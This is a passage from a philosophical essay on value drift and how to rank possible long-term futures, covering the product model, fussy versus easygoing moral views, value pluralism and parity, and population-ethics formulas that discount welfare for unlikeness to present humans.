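These results depend on the factors being independent, but the same wisdom, wealth or good government might raise all of them together. In the extreme case, where all five always have the same score, the expected product rises from 0.03 to about 0.17, and about 13 percent of futures are mostly-great. Factors can also work against each other, for example if making people safer makes them less free, which would make good futures rarer than the model predicts.

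The choice of factors matters just as much. Suppose Changed people scores 1 on everything except romance, where it scores 0.1. If romance is a separate factor, the future keeps a tenth of its value. If romance is one third of a broader factor for close relationships, that factor scores 0.7 and the future keeps 70 percent, even though the inhabitants' lives are the same in both cases. Each added factor also halves the expected value, so with a hundred factors it would be less than one part in 10³⁰. The model shows how a small flaw could be ruinous, but we can't use it to determine whether the loss of romance is such a flaw.

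Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model by comparing it to individual well-being. A man might have a good job, close friends and a happy marriage but suffer from chronic pain. They suggest that his well-being could be closer to an average person's than to that of the people whose lives are going best. This is plausible, but it is a much smaller loss than nine tenths. Most people in his position would say that their marriage and friendships still make life better, which suggests that the goods in a life partly multiply and partly add up.

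A published criticism of the model is that a scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent futures worse than extinction. A civilisation might punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or spread suffering wild animals to other planets. Allowing negative scores would not solve the problem, because scores of −0.5 on two factors would multiply to a positive number.

### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model is only one way of valuing futures, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views in general make a mostly-great future hard to reach. They call a view fussy if few futures come close to the best feasible one by its standards, and easygoing if many do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future by its standards is less than 1 percent, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

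Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. About a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and they are free and very happy. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. On most of the views they examine, this future is far from the best anyone could hope for, although many of us would think it close.

**Unbounded views** set no limit on how much value a world can contain. The most plausible of them are linear, meaning that twice the resources, equally well used, can produce twice the value. The total view is the standard example. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People like us, confined to a few planets, would achieve far less.

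Scale is not enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resource is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are vastly better than typical ones. Suppose the best use of a star yields 1,000 units of value and an ordinary pleasant use yields 1. A civilisation that used every star in the ordinary way would achieve 0.1% of the possible value. If the best use yielded only 2 units, the same civilisation would achieve half and count as mostly-great.

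The evidence for fat tails is weak. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that both were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These answers measure remembered intensity, and a more intense experience may not be proportionally more valuable. It is also unclear how they bear on what a star could support.

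**Bounded views** set an upper limit on value. One reason to accept a limit is that linear views seem fanatical. They rank a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it probably makes little practical difference. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, in which case humanity can change the total only slightly. Additional value counts for less as the total approaches the limit, but within such a small range each addition counts for about the same, just as a billionaire benefits about as much from a second hundred dollars as from the first. The view then behaves like a linear one and is fussy for the same reasons.

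A limit on the difference that humanity makes could produce an easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank one option above another even when the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. The result also depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *v* a function that flattens out as amounts grow:

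- **Separate counting:** V = v(g) + v(−b)
- **Joint counting:** V = v(g − b)

The essay compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. For a simple function with limits of 1 and −1, in which *x* units of good are worth x/(1 + x) and *x* units of bad are worth the same amount below zero, the values are:

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
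| **Separate counting** | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| **Joint counting** | 0.90 | 0.83 |

With separate counting, the single unit of bad lowers the total value by more than the five extra units of good raise it. The effect is extreme in a large civilisation. Suppose that a good society around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and that an equal amount of bad gets halfway to the lower one. Suppose also that a civilisation spans all 10²² reachable stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, that share would be about four millionths of a cent. The civilisation would still contain a star system's worth of bad things, enough to cancel half the value of everything else.

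Joint counting avoids this and gives the only clearly easygoing view, but it has an odd consequence of its own. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to bring its total value to zero, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly-great. If there is also no lower limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may even favour extinction.

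Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. People who are unsure which view is right could take an average. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, someone equally confident in all three would value it at about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly-great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that choice arbitrary. On the methods they find more plausible, the linear view carries more weight because it is unbounded, so the combined view is fussier.

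All these comparisons require us to rank every pair of futures and give each one a number. Some people can't do this. Nora may think that Unfamiliar minds is neither better than Familiar people, nor worse, nor equally good, perhaps because they contain goods she can't compare. Someone else may refuse any gamble that carries a risk of extinction, however small, so no gamble is exactly as good to him as common-sense utopia. Neither of them is necessarily mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave such views aside, so their survey doesn't establish that Nora's view is fussy. For her, a future may not capture any definite share of the achievable value.

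### Good futures that fall far short

A fussy view can give a future a very low score without implying that anything in it is bad. Suppose the present world is worth 1 unit, common-sense utopia is worth 1,000, and the best feasible future is worth 10 million. On a scale where the best feasible future scores 1, common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001, though it is a thousand times as good as the world today. Its inhabitants' happiness and friendships are as real as they would be if nothing better were possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that such futures could be wonderful in absolute terms.

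Fussiness is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's thesis. He predicts a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss, which is a claim about its total value. A fussy view may imply only that a future contains a small share of the value that was possible, and that share could still be a great deal. A future of changed people might contain a ten-thousandth of the achievable value and still be a lovely place to live.

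A future of people like us could fall just as far short. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, treated women as inferiors or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. If an earlier century had fixed its values permanently, it would have kept its mistakes too. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present also has serious flaws, such as the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals every year. A society that kept our values might also stay small, because few people today think a larger happy population would be better. On the total view, staying small could by itself lose almost all the value that society could have had.

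In the product model, whether drift raises the expected value of the future depends on whether our values already have a serious flaw. Suppose present values would produce a future that scores 0.9 on all five factors, for a product of 0.59. If drift replaces one factor, chosen at random, with a random score, the expected product falls to 0.33. Now suppose present values would produce 0.9 on four factors but only 0.1 on the fifth, perhaps because of a mistake nobody has noticed. The product is 0.066. The same kind of drift would make this future worse 74 percent of the time, but the expected product would rise to 0.095, because the gain is very large when drift happens to correct the flaw.

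## What value pluralism implies about drift

Giving a future a score such as 0.59 assumes that one scale can measure everything good in it. Value pluralists doubt this. They think there are several basic goods, none of which is a form of another, and that having more of one can mean having less of another. Pluralism would explain why Nora cannot rank Unfamiliar minds against Familiar people. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to rank futures by how closely they resemble the present.

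### Pluralism and relativism

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas, did much to popularise pluralism. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The One and the Many*, he recalls his shock at realising that the supreme values people have pursued might not all be compatible. Until then, he had assumed that true answers to the central problems of life could not conflict. If they can, no future will contain everything good, however rich and wise its inhabitants are.

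Berlin denied that his pluralism made him a relativist. In *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), an excerpt from his writing, he describes a relativist as someone who treats the choice between kindness and concentration camps like the choice between coffee with milk and coffee without. He rejected that view, believing that people seek many values but only a finite number, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122. A monk and a merchant may be pursuing different real goods, but what a concentration camp guard pursues is not a real good.

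First Things objects that if we must simply choose among several "true" moralities, "true" can only mean "true for you" or "true for me", which is relativism again. The objection is stronger against whole moralities than against goods, because one morality may forbid what another requires, and then they can't both be right about the same act. Goods don't contradict each other in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Both careers are worthwhile, and this is true for everyone, including people who would hate them. Raz adds that neither career seems better and that they don't seem equally good either.

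### Two starting points

Present humans disagree about which goods matter most, so anyone who measures resemblance to "us" has to choose which humans to use for the comparison. Suppose humanity today consists of hill people and coast people, who rank four goods differently. Four goods make six pairs, so each disagreement about how to rank a pair adds 1/6 to the value distance.

| | Ranking, highest first | Distance from hill people | Distance from coast people |
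|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill people** | loyalty, freedom, knowledge, comfort | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Coast people** | freedom, knowledge, loyalty, comfort | 1/3 | 0 |
| **A future of clans** | loyalty, freedom, comfort, knowledge | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| **A future of free cities** | freedom, knowledge, comfort, loyalty | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The clans are closer to the hill people and the free cities are closer to the coast people, so the ranking depends on which group we start from. Averaging across the two groups doesn't help much. If hill people are 60 percent of the population, the average distance is 0.30 for the clans and about 0.37 for the free cities. If they are 40 percent, the two figures swap. The value of a society ten thousand years from now would then depend on which group had more children this century.

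A defender of the intrinsic claim could measure each future's distance from the present group nearest to it. The clans and the free cities then tie at 1/6. But this makes resemblance very easy to achieve, because a single present-day commune with opinions like those of Changed people would make them count as about as close to us as Familiar people.

She could also count only the values that present people share. The hill and coast people agree on four of the six pairs, and each of the two futures departs from one of those four, so the futures tie again. But the inhabitants of a future of resorts might rank comfort first, then knowledge, freedom and loyalty. They would reverse all four shared judgments, and they would be further from both present groups than either the clans or the free cities are. So disagreement among present humans rules out some comparisons of distance but not others.

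Defenders of the standard claim also have to address this disagreement, since hill people and coast people may judge the same future differently. They can hope that the two groups would agree after enough reflection, which is the hypothesis Carlsmith called convenient. Pluralism is a reason to doubt that hypothesis. If more than one ordering of real goods is reasonable, both groups could learn every fact, make no mistakes, and still disagree.

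### When neither future is better

The existence of several kinds of good does not by itself make futures impossible to rank. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a lifetime's achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being than an apple pie does, even though no unit measures both contributions. She uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to show that some things cannot be ranked against each other.

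Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but you may find that the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If so, the sorbet and the original pie were not equally good, because if they had been, the improved pie would taste better than the sorbet.

Someone who admires both ways of life could reason in the same way about Familiar people and Changed people:

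1. Familiar people is neither better nor worse than Changed people.
2. Familiar people with a cure for hay fever is better than Familiar people without one.
3. Familiar people with the cure is still not better than Changed people.
4. If the two original futures were equally good, the cure would have made Familiar people better than Changed people. So they are not equally good.

All four steps have to concern the same kind of goodness. The Familiar people future is plainly better for privacy and the Changed people future for company, but the argument is about how good each future is when all relevant respects are taken together.

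One possible explanation for this conclusion is that one future is better but we can't tell which. Chang's reply, in the case of desserts, is that you are the authority on what tastes good to you. That reply is much weaker for futures, since nobody has lived in Changed people or has that kind of authority on its value.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) gives a more abstract version of the argument that does not rely on any particular verdict. Applied to futures, it starts with a series of versions of Familiar people, in which everyone's healthy life is one minute longer in each version than in the one before. The series begins with twenty sickly years, which is clearly worse than Changed people, and ends with five hundred healthy ones, which is clearly better. It seems that no single minute could turn a worse future into a better one, so some version in the middle must be neither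 better nor worse than Changed people. That version can't be exactly equal to Changed people either, because then taking away half a minute would make it worse and adding half a minute would make it better, though those two versions differ by only a minute.

Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning because it resembles the old argument that losing one hair can never make a man bald. Some of them, including John Broome, think that when two options seem impossible to rank, the comparison is vague. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that Familiar people is better. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness.

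If neither future is better and the two are not equal, they may be incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. Chang thinks that many such pairs are instead "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement in one would not make him more creative than the other. But Mozart is certainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor whom Chang calls Talentlessi. She imagines a row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so if such a small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, he is comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo.

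A similar row could run from Familiar people down to a version in which everyone is in constant agony. Changed people is far better than that version and therefore comparable with it, so by Chang's reasoning it is also comparable with Familiar people. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague, so this argument has the same fault as the one about the bald man. If he is right, the argument fails to establish parity, though parity might still exist.

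Parity would also count against the weak form of the intrinsic claim. Even a tiny bonus for resemblance would make Familiar people better if they and Changed people were otherwise exactly equal, but if the two are on a par, a small bonus may have no more effect than the whipped cream. On Chang's view, a person choosing between options on a par can commit to one and so create a reason to stay with it. Present people could commit to romantic love in this way without claiming that a future without it would be worse.

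### A different mix of goods

Changed people has lost romantic love and privacy. It has also gained something, if living with thirty-nine others brings a candour and shared affection that couples living in private seldom have. A pluralist who thinks these are real goods will describe the change as a loss of some goods and a gain of others. She won't infer from the losses alone that the future is worse, because if Berlin is right, every future, including Familiar people, lacks some goods. She also doesn't have to value a future by multiplying its scores on each good, which would let a low score on romance cancel out high scores on the others.

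However, the gains have to be real. Kit, with his soup, dry bed and box to tick, also has a different mix of things from ours, but calling it a mix of goods assumes that these things are worth as much as what they replaced, and his contentment doesn't show that they are. If a society gave up romance and gained nothing in return, a pluralist could say without hesitation that it had become worse.

In an exchange about Berlin, the philosopher John Gray and Parfit disagreed about whether pluralists are entitled to such judgments. Gray took incommensurability to rule out progress or decline across different traditions. Parfit (1991) replied that this was not Berlin's thesis and did not follow from it. Two artists from different traditions may be in the same league, neither better than the other nor exactly equal, and both may still be better than a minor artist from either tradition. Ages and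 cultures can be related in the same way. So a pluralist might place Familiar people and Changed people in one league, and a future of contented soup-eaters well below it.

### The loss of a whole kind of good

Pluralism also gives a reason to be cautious about drift. Suppose a future society has no friendship but understands the universe ten times better than we do. For a hedonist, friendship matters because it is pleasant, so enough pleasure from physics could replace it completely. A pluralist may agree that this future is better overall but still think it lacks something that no amount of physics can supply.

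It is easy to exaggerate what follows from this. James Griffin argued that a loss can be irreplaceable even when the options are perfectly comparable. Someone who prefers vanilla may rightly choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, and yet the vanilla doesn't give her what the chocolate would have. Some philosophers think that regret can be rational in such cases. So the disappearance of friendship gives a pluralist something to regret, but it does not tell her that the future is worse, or even that the two futures are hard to compare. (Her regret concerns a kind of good, and differs from attachment to particular existing things, such as one old friendship.)

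A kind of good can also disappear without any visible change in how people live. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. He thinks this is because refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not think it is because companionship is worth more than any sum, since in his view people who choose money over companionship are not acting against reason. If he is right, drift could destroy this kind of companionship merely by making people willing to put a price on it, even if they stayed with their spouses and never accepted an offer.

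Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That dependence is also worrying when values drift. If a good exists only within a convention, it will vanish when the convention does, and later generations who trade time with their spouses for money will not be making a mistake that anyone could point out.

Long sequences of changes are dangerous for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who chooses a musical career over a legal one, later switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then switches to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each new career is on a par with the one before it, so each move seems permissible, but she ends up clearly worse off. Broome says that there is nothing irrational in this if she repudiates her earlier choice each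 time. Successive generations could do the same. One might give up couples for large households, and a later one might return to couples with a little less affection than before, each sincerely rejecting the values of the last. After twenty such changes, people might have plainly worse marriages than we do, although no generation chose something worse than the alternative.

Caution of this kind does not always favour keeping things as they are. If Bostrom is right that there are valuable ways of living nobody has explored, a society that never changes will miss whole kinds of good too. The conflicts Berlin describes arise mostly within one life or one society. Ilo can't both share everything with forty people and keep a private marriage, but a civilisation with many settlements could contain both ways of life. A pluralist should therefore worry more about drift that takes all communities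 the same way than about drift that takes them in different directions. The 18th-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, whom Berlin studied, would have agreed that uniform drift is dangerous. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought a group's values were unique and irreplaceable, and that transplanting alien standards was harmful.

### Values beyond the human horizon

Berlin's pluralism covers only the values that a person can pursue while keeping what he calls "my human semblance, my human character". These values lie within a common human horizon, so people with very different aims can still understand one another. Someone who would never enter a monastery can imagine what draws a monk there. Berlin uses this capacity for understanding to distinguish differences in values from differences of taste and from madness.

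The case in "Changed people" falls within Berlin's horizon, because we can imagine enjoying a noisy house, and its inhabitants understand our love stories well enough to pity the characters. The merging in "Unfamiliar minds" is harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* finds "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his account of pluralism, and his idea of a horizon allows at least two answers about whether the merging falls within it.

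On one reading, nothing beyond the horizon has value. Merging is then not a good, because no human could pursue it and remain human. This would bring pluralism close to the strong intrinsic claim, but with many goods instead of one, all of them human. Berlin's words don't require this reading, since he says that the number of *human* values is finite, which leaves open whether other beings have values of their own.

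On the other reading, the horizon is only the limit of what we can understand. Merging may then be a great good, but pluralism gives us no reason to think so. Berlin could tell the monk's values from a meaningless obsession because he could see what was attractive about them. If we can't see what is attractive about merging, we can't tell it from a meaningless obsession like ticking a box every evening. A pluralist who says that the merged beings have "different values" is assuming that merging is a value at all, which she needs to show.

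The second reading seems more reasonable, as Bostrom's example of children and romantic love suggests. It also allows for partial understanding. If the merged beings say that merging ends loneliness, we can grasp that much of its value, even if we don't understand the rest. But understanding a goal is not enough to make it a good, as the example of the machines with the human charter shows.

### What is left of the two claims

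Suppose two goods are at stake, private love and common life, and it is reasonable to give private love any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and common life the rest. The future Familiar people scores 8 for private love and 3 for common life, and Changed people scores 2 and 9. The cure for hay fever adds 0.1 to both scores for Familiar people. In a fourth future, Lonely people, the inhabitants have given up romance and gained nothing, so it scores 2 and 3.

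| | Value with weight 0.3 on private love | Value with weight 0.7 on private love |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar people** | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| **Familiar people with the cure** | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| **Changed people** | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| **Lonely people** | 2.7 | 2.3 |

One way to read these figures is as a range of values for each future. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, discusses a rule for comparing such ranges from the philosopher Joshua Gert, on which one thing is better than another only if its whole range is higher. She argues that the rule breaks basic principles of comparison. The table shows one difficulty, which is that the ranges for Familiar people with and without the cure overlap almost completely, so curing hay fever doesn't count as an improvement under the rule.

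It works better to compare the futures one weight at a time. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that the two are on a par if reason permits either preference. Under every reasonable weight, the cure is an improvement and Lonely people is worst. Whether Familiar people ranks above Changed people depends on the weight, so we may prefer either, and the two are on a par.

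Under value pluralism, the standard claim survives but becomes less precise. Present values no longer give a complete ranking of futures, but the Lonely people future is still bad by those values, and a future of universal torture would be bad under any weights that a sane person might choose. Most of the lost precision concerns futures like Changed people, which the claim's defenders most wanted to evaluate.

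Pluralism weakens the intrinsic claim more, but doesn't contradict it, since a pluralist can add resemblance to her list of goods. She would have to say whether she means resemblance to the hill people or the coast people, and why likeness to that group is good in itself. She would also risk counting the same loss twice. If her list already includes romantic love and privacy, she has counted their absence from Changed people before she considers whether its inhabitants resemble us. To show that resemblance belongs on the list too, she would need to compare two futures with the same other goods in the same amounts, one familiar and one strange, and give a reason to think the familiar one better.

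## Population ethics and a discount for unlikeness

A formula makes the intrinsic claim easier to test. The simplest one starts from the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, and gives less weight to the welfare of people who are unlike us:

V = w(d₁) × u₁ + w(d₂) × u₂ + … + w(dₙ) × uₙ

For each inhabitant, u is welfare and d is distance from present humans. The weight w is 1 when the distance is zero and falls as the distance grows. If w stayed at 1 whatever the distance, the formula would be the ordinary total view. (To cover Unfamiliar minds, d would also have to measure how far experiences differ.)

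Suppose that Familiar people contains ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and Changed people contains forty billion with a welfare of 60 each. On the total view, Familiar people is worth 500 billion and Changed people 2,400 billion. If we give the welfare of the inhabitants of Changed people a weight of 0.2, their future is worth 480 billion, slightly less than Familiar people.

This result depends heavily on the weight, and the intrinsic claim doesn't specify what the weight should be. At 0.21, Changed people would be worth 504 billion and come out ahead. It would also come out ahead at 0.2 if it had fifty billion inhabitants. At a weight of 0.2, it takes five times as much welfare in unlike people to match a given amount in familiar ones, but a large enough population can always supply it.

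Someone who holds the strong form of the claim could give no weight to lives that differ from ours beyond some point, or could say that unlike lives have some value but no number of them is worth as much as one familiar life. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this kind of ranking lexical, and thinks it plausible that no number of contented oysters could be worth as much as the life of Socrates. But Ilo is much closer to us than an oyster is, and a series of small differences connects her way of life to ours. It is hard to believe that one more changed opinion, somewhere in that series, makes a life incomparably less valuable.

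Other discounts have a longer history. *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* mentions proposals to give less weight to future well-being or, as the economist Partha Dasgupta recommended, to the well-being of merely possible people. Parfit rejected discounting for time. He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He accepted that distance in time roughly correlates with things that matter, such as how well we can predict the effects of our actions, but thought the correlation too rough to justify the discount.

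A similar reply applies to unlikeness. If the inhabitants of Changed people are less happy or less free than we are, that already lowers u, so w has to represent some further loss.

### A change that benefits everyone

Suppose the ten billion people with a welfare of 50 try living in households of forty. They come to love it, everyone's welfare rises to 60, and their new values differ enough from ours that w falls to 0.8. Under the formula, the value of their world falls from 500 billion to 480 billion, even though the same people exist before and after and every one of them is better off.

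This conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. A theorem shows that changing the numbers would not remove the conflict. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) proves that a method will sometimes rank one state of the world above another that everyone strictly prefers if it gives each state a score, takes account of something besides individuals' utilities, and responds continuously to the amount of some good.

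To see why, suppose a method ranks a familiar future above an unfamiliar one, although each person has the same utility in both. Now suppose everyone in the unfamiliar future gets slightly more of something they enjoy. If the gain is small enough, the method still ranks the familiar future higher, even though everyone is better off in the unfamiliar one.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that the theorem covers only choices in which individuals' utility functions stay the same, and Kaplow and Shavell agreed that extending it to societies with different utility functions takes further assumptions. When people drift into loving large households, their preferences change, so a defender of the discount could deny that everyone has gained in the sense the theorem requires. But the formula scores the two ways of life at 50 and 60 on a single scale, so a defender who uses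 those scores has already accepted that everyone gained.

She could instead accept the result and point out that other views have similar results. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines a series of changes, in each of which the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. In one change the world also loses Mozart's music, in the next Haydn's, and in later ones Venice and Verona. A perfectionist may say that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. Parfit admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him. He thought it had some plausibility in the case of Mozart, but none once the best thing left to lose was a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*.

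Perfectionists share the defender's regret at losing Mozart's music, but their view gives the discount little support. They regret the loss because the music is superb. If the inhabitants of Changed people composed something better, perfectionists would have no objection left, but the discount would still apply.

### Suffering in unlike minds

Suppose the formula gives the suffering of unlike beings a weight of 0.2, and a rescuer can spare either a human 40 units of suffering or one of the beings in Unfamiliar minds 150 units. Under the formula, the being's suffering counts for only 30 units, so the rescuer should help the human.

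The formula also gives a strange result for terrible futures. If ten billion familiar people each have a welfare of −50, their world is worth −500 billion. If their rulers alter them until their weight is 0.2, and they suffer just as much as before, it is worth −100 billion. The formula therefore counts making the victims less like us as an improvement of 400 billion, even though no one suffers less.

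Some philosophers defend unequal weights for animals. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), Brouwer and van der Deijl use "unitarianism" for the common view that the same interests count equally whoever has them. In his Uehiro lectures, *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2016), Shelly Kagan explores a hierarchical alternative, on which animals differ from people, and from one another, in how much their goods and bads matter.

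A hierarchy of this kind supports the discount only if it is based on likeness to present humans. If it is based on mental capacities, Ilo ranks level with us, since hers are the same as ours, and a merged mind of several thousand members might rank far above us and so have a weight greater than 1.

### Discounting only the good

The defender could count suffering in full wherever it occurs and discount only what is good. A being whose life contains 50 units of good and 20 of bad has a welfare of 30 and is glad to be alive. With a weight of 0.2 on the good, its life scores 0.2 × 50 − 20 = −10, so creating it makes the world worse. Forty billion such lives would be worth −400 billion, and an empty world would be better. The score is negative at any weight below 0.4.

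Parfit found a similar problem in a theory that put an upper limit on the value of extra happiness in any period but no limit on the badness of extra suffering. He compared ten billion people whose lives are about as good as the average life today with a much larger population whose lives are far better but each contain some intense suffering. Once the value of happiness has reached its limit, each additional person's suffering makes the outcome worse, while their happiness adds no value. The theory therefore ranks the larger population as worse if it is big enough. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion.

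His remedy was to separate suffering within a life worth living, which he called compensated, from suffering within a life that is not worth living. An extra life that contains only compensated suffering does not make the outcome worse. The defender can similarly work out each life's net welfare first, then discount it if it is positive and count it in full if it is negative. The being with 50 units of good and 20 of bad then scores 0.2 × 30 = 6.

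This works for single lives but not for populations. Suppose that out of every hundred beings, ninety-nine have a welfare of 10 and one has an incurable illness and a welfare of −300. Their total welfare is 690, which would be their score if they were people like us. With the revised discount, the good lives count for 198 and the bad one still counts for −300, so they score −102. This implies that it would be better if none of them existed, although nearly all of them live well.

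Parfit found that his own remedy failed in much the same way. He imagined an enormous population in which one person in ten billion had an illness that made life not worth living. His theory implied that this would be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same lives were spread over many centuries. He called this the Absurd Conclusion, and decided that a theory that sets no limit on the badness of lives not worth living must also set no limit on the value of good lives.

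The defender can still appeal to Parfit's distinction between the value a life has for the person who lives it and the value it adds to the outcome. She can consistently say that merged beings have excellent lives that add very little value to the world. Parfit first applied the distinction to extra people with a very high quality of life, but only on the assumption that the value of extra happiness had reached its limit. After he gave up that limit, he considered applying the distinction only to lives below a certain quality. The defender's formula also sets no limit, so she needs another reason to apply the distinction to lives that may be better than ours.

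### A chain of generations

Suppose that w = 1 − d, that each generation's values move 0.08 further in the same direction, and that each generation's welfare is 10 percent higher than the last. A generation that measures distance from itself gives its children a weight of 0.92. By its standard their lives are worth 0.92 × 1.10 = 1.012 times its own, so it approves of the change. Every later generation reasons in the same way about its own children. By our standard, however, the series looks like this:

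| Generations from now | Distance from us | Weight | Welfare (ours = 1) | Value by our standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.012 |
| **2** | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.21 | 1.016 |
| **4** | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.996 |
| **6** | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| **10** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.59 | 0.52 |

We would like the drift to stop after two generations, but nobody in the series has a reason to stop it. The tenth generation has about half the value of our own by our standard, even though its welfare is more than two and a half times ours.

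Parfit uses a similar argument about overpopulation, in which every step is an improvement by the same standard, so the last outcome must be better than the first. In the generational chain, each step is an improvement by the standard of the generation that takes it, so we can't conclude anything about the series as a whole.

The defender can insist that distance always means distance from people alive now. Later generations would then have to use the same standard. The sixth generation would have to regard a 10 percent gain for its children as a change for the worse, because the children would be less like people who died long before. If each generation measures from itself instead, no future has a single value, and the intrinsic claim begins to turn into the partiality claim.

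The conflict disappears if the weight falls by 8 percent for every 0.08 of distance, instead of by a fixed amount. Parents still give their children a weight of 0.92, but we give the tenth generation a weight of 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43, instead of 0.20. Its value by our standard is 1.13, and we approve of the whole series. In general, with this weighting function, if each generation approves of the next, we will approve of them all, because the distance between the ends of a chain can't be greater than the sum of its steps. The defender gives up little by adopting this function, so the chain is a much less serious problem for her than the other three.

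### Adding resemblance instead of multiplying by it

The weight causes trouble partly because it multiplies welfare. A defender could leave welfare alone and treat resemblance as a separate good:

V = total welfare + b × (1 − d)

Here b is the bonus for a future exactly like the present. If b is 100 billion and Changed people is at a distance of 0.8, Familiar people is worth 600 billion and Changed people 2,420 billion. Suffering now counts in full in every kind of mind, and the being with 50 units of good and 20 of bad adds 30. The bonus falls in proportion to distance, so a long series of changes cannot reduce it by more than the sum of the reductions from each step. The generational chain therefore causes no conflict either.

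The formula still ranks some changes that benefit everyone as worse. If ten billion people each gain 1 unit of welfare from a change that moves them 0.2 away from us, total welfare rises by 10 billion but the bonus falls by 20 billion. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem makes this unavoidable unless resemblance only breaks ties between futures with exactly equal total welfare, in which case it would hardly ever matter. But the theorem counts equally against the principle that punishments should fit crimes, and against any other non-welfare good that can outweigh small gains in welfare. A value pluralist will probably already have accepted this implication, so it is not a special reason to deny that resemblance is a good.

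The size of the bonus is a greater difficulty. A fixed bonus of 100 billion matters a good deal to a world of ten billion people, but almost nothing to one of a hundred trillion. The defender could instead give the bonus to each person, so that a familiar life counts for its welfare plus b and a life at a distance of 0.8 counts for its welfare plus 0.2b. To rank Familiar people above Changed people, b would have to be more than 950, which is nineteen times the welfare of each familiar person. A human in torment, with a welfare of −500, would then add more than 450 to the value of the world because of their resemblance to us. Restricting the bonus to lives worth living prevents this, but resemblance would still contribute far more to the value of Familiar people than welfare does.

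### Average, critical-level and variable-value views

The total view might seem to favor Changed people only because that future has a larger population. Other population views give less weight to size, and we can compare the same two futures using those that depend only on numbers and welfare.

| View | What it measures | Familiar people | Changed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | Sum of welfare | 500 billion | 2,400 billion |
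| **Average** | Welfare per person | 50 | 60 |
| **Critical-level** (level of 20) | Sum of each person's welfare minus 20 | 300 billion | 1,600 billion |
| **Variable-value** | Average × N/(N + 10), with N in billions | 25 | 48 |

The changed people future is better on all four views because its inhabitants are more numerous and better off. None of the views gives weight to resemblance, so anyone who defends a discount for unlikeness has to add that weight separately.

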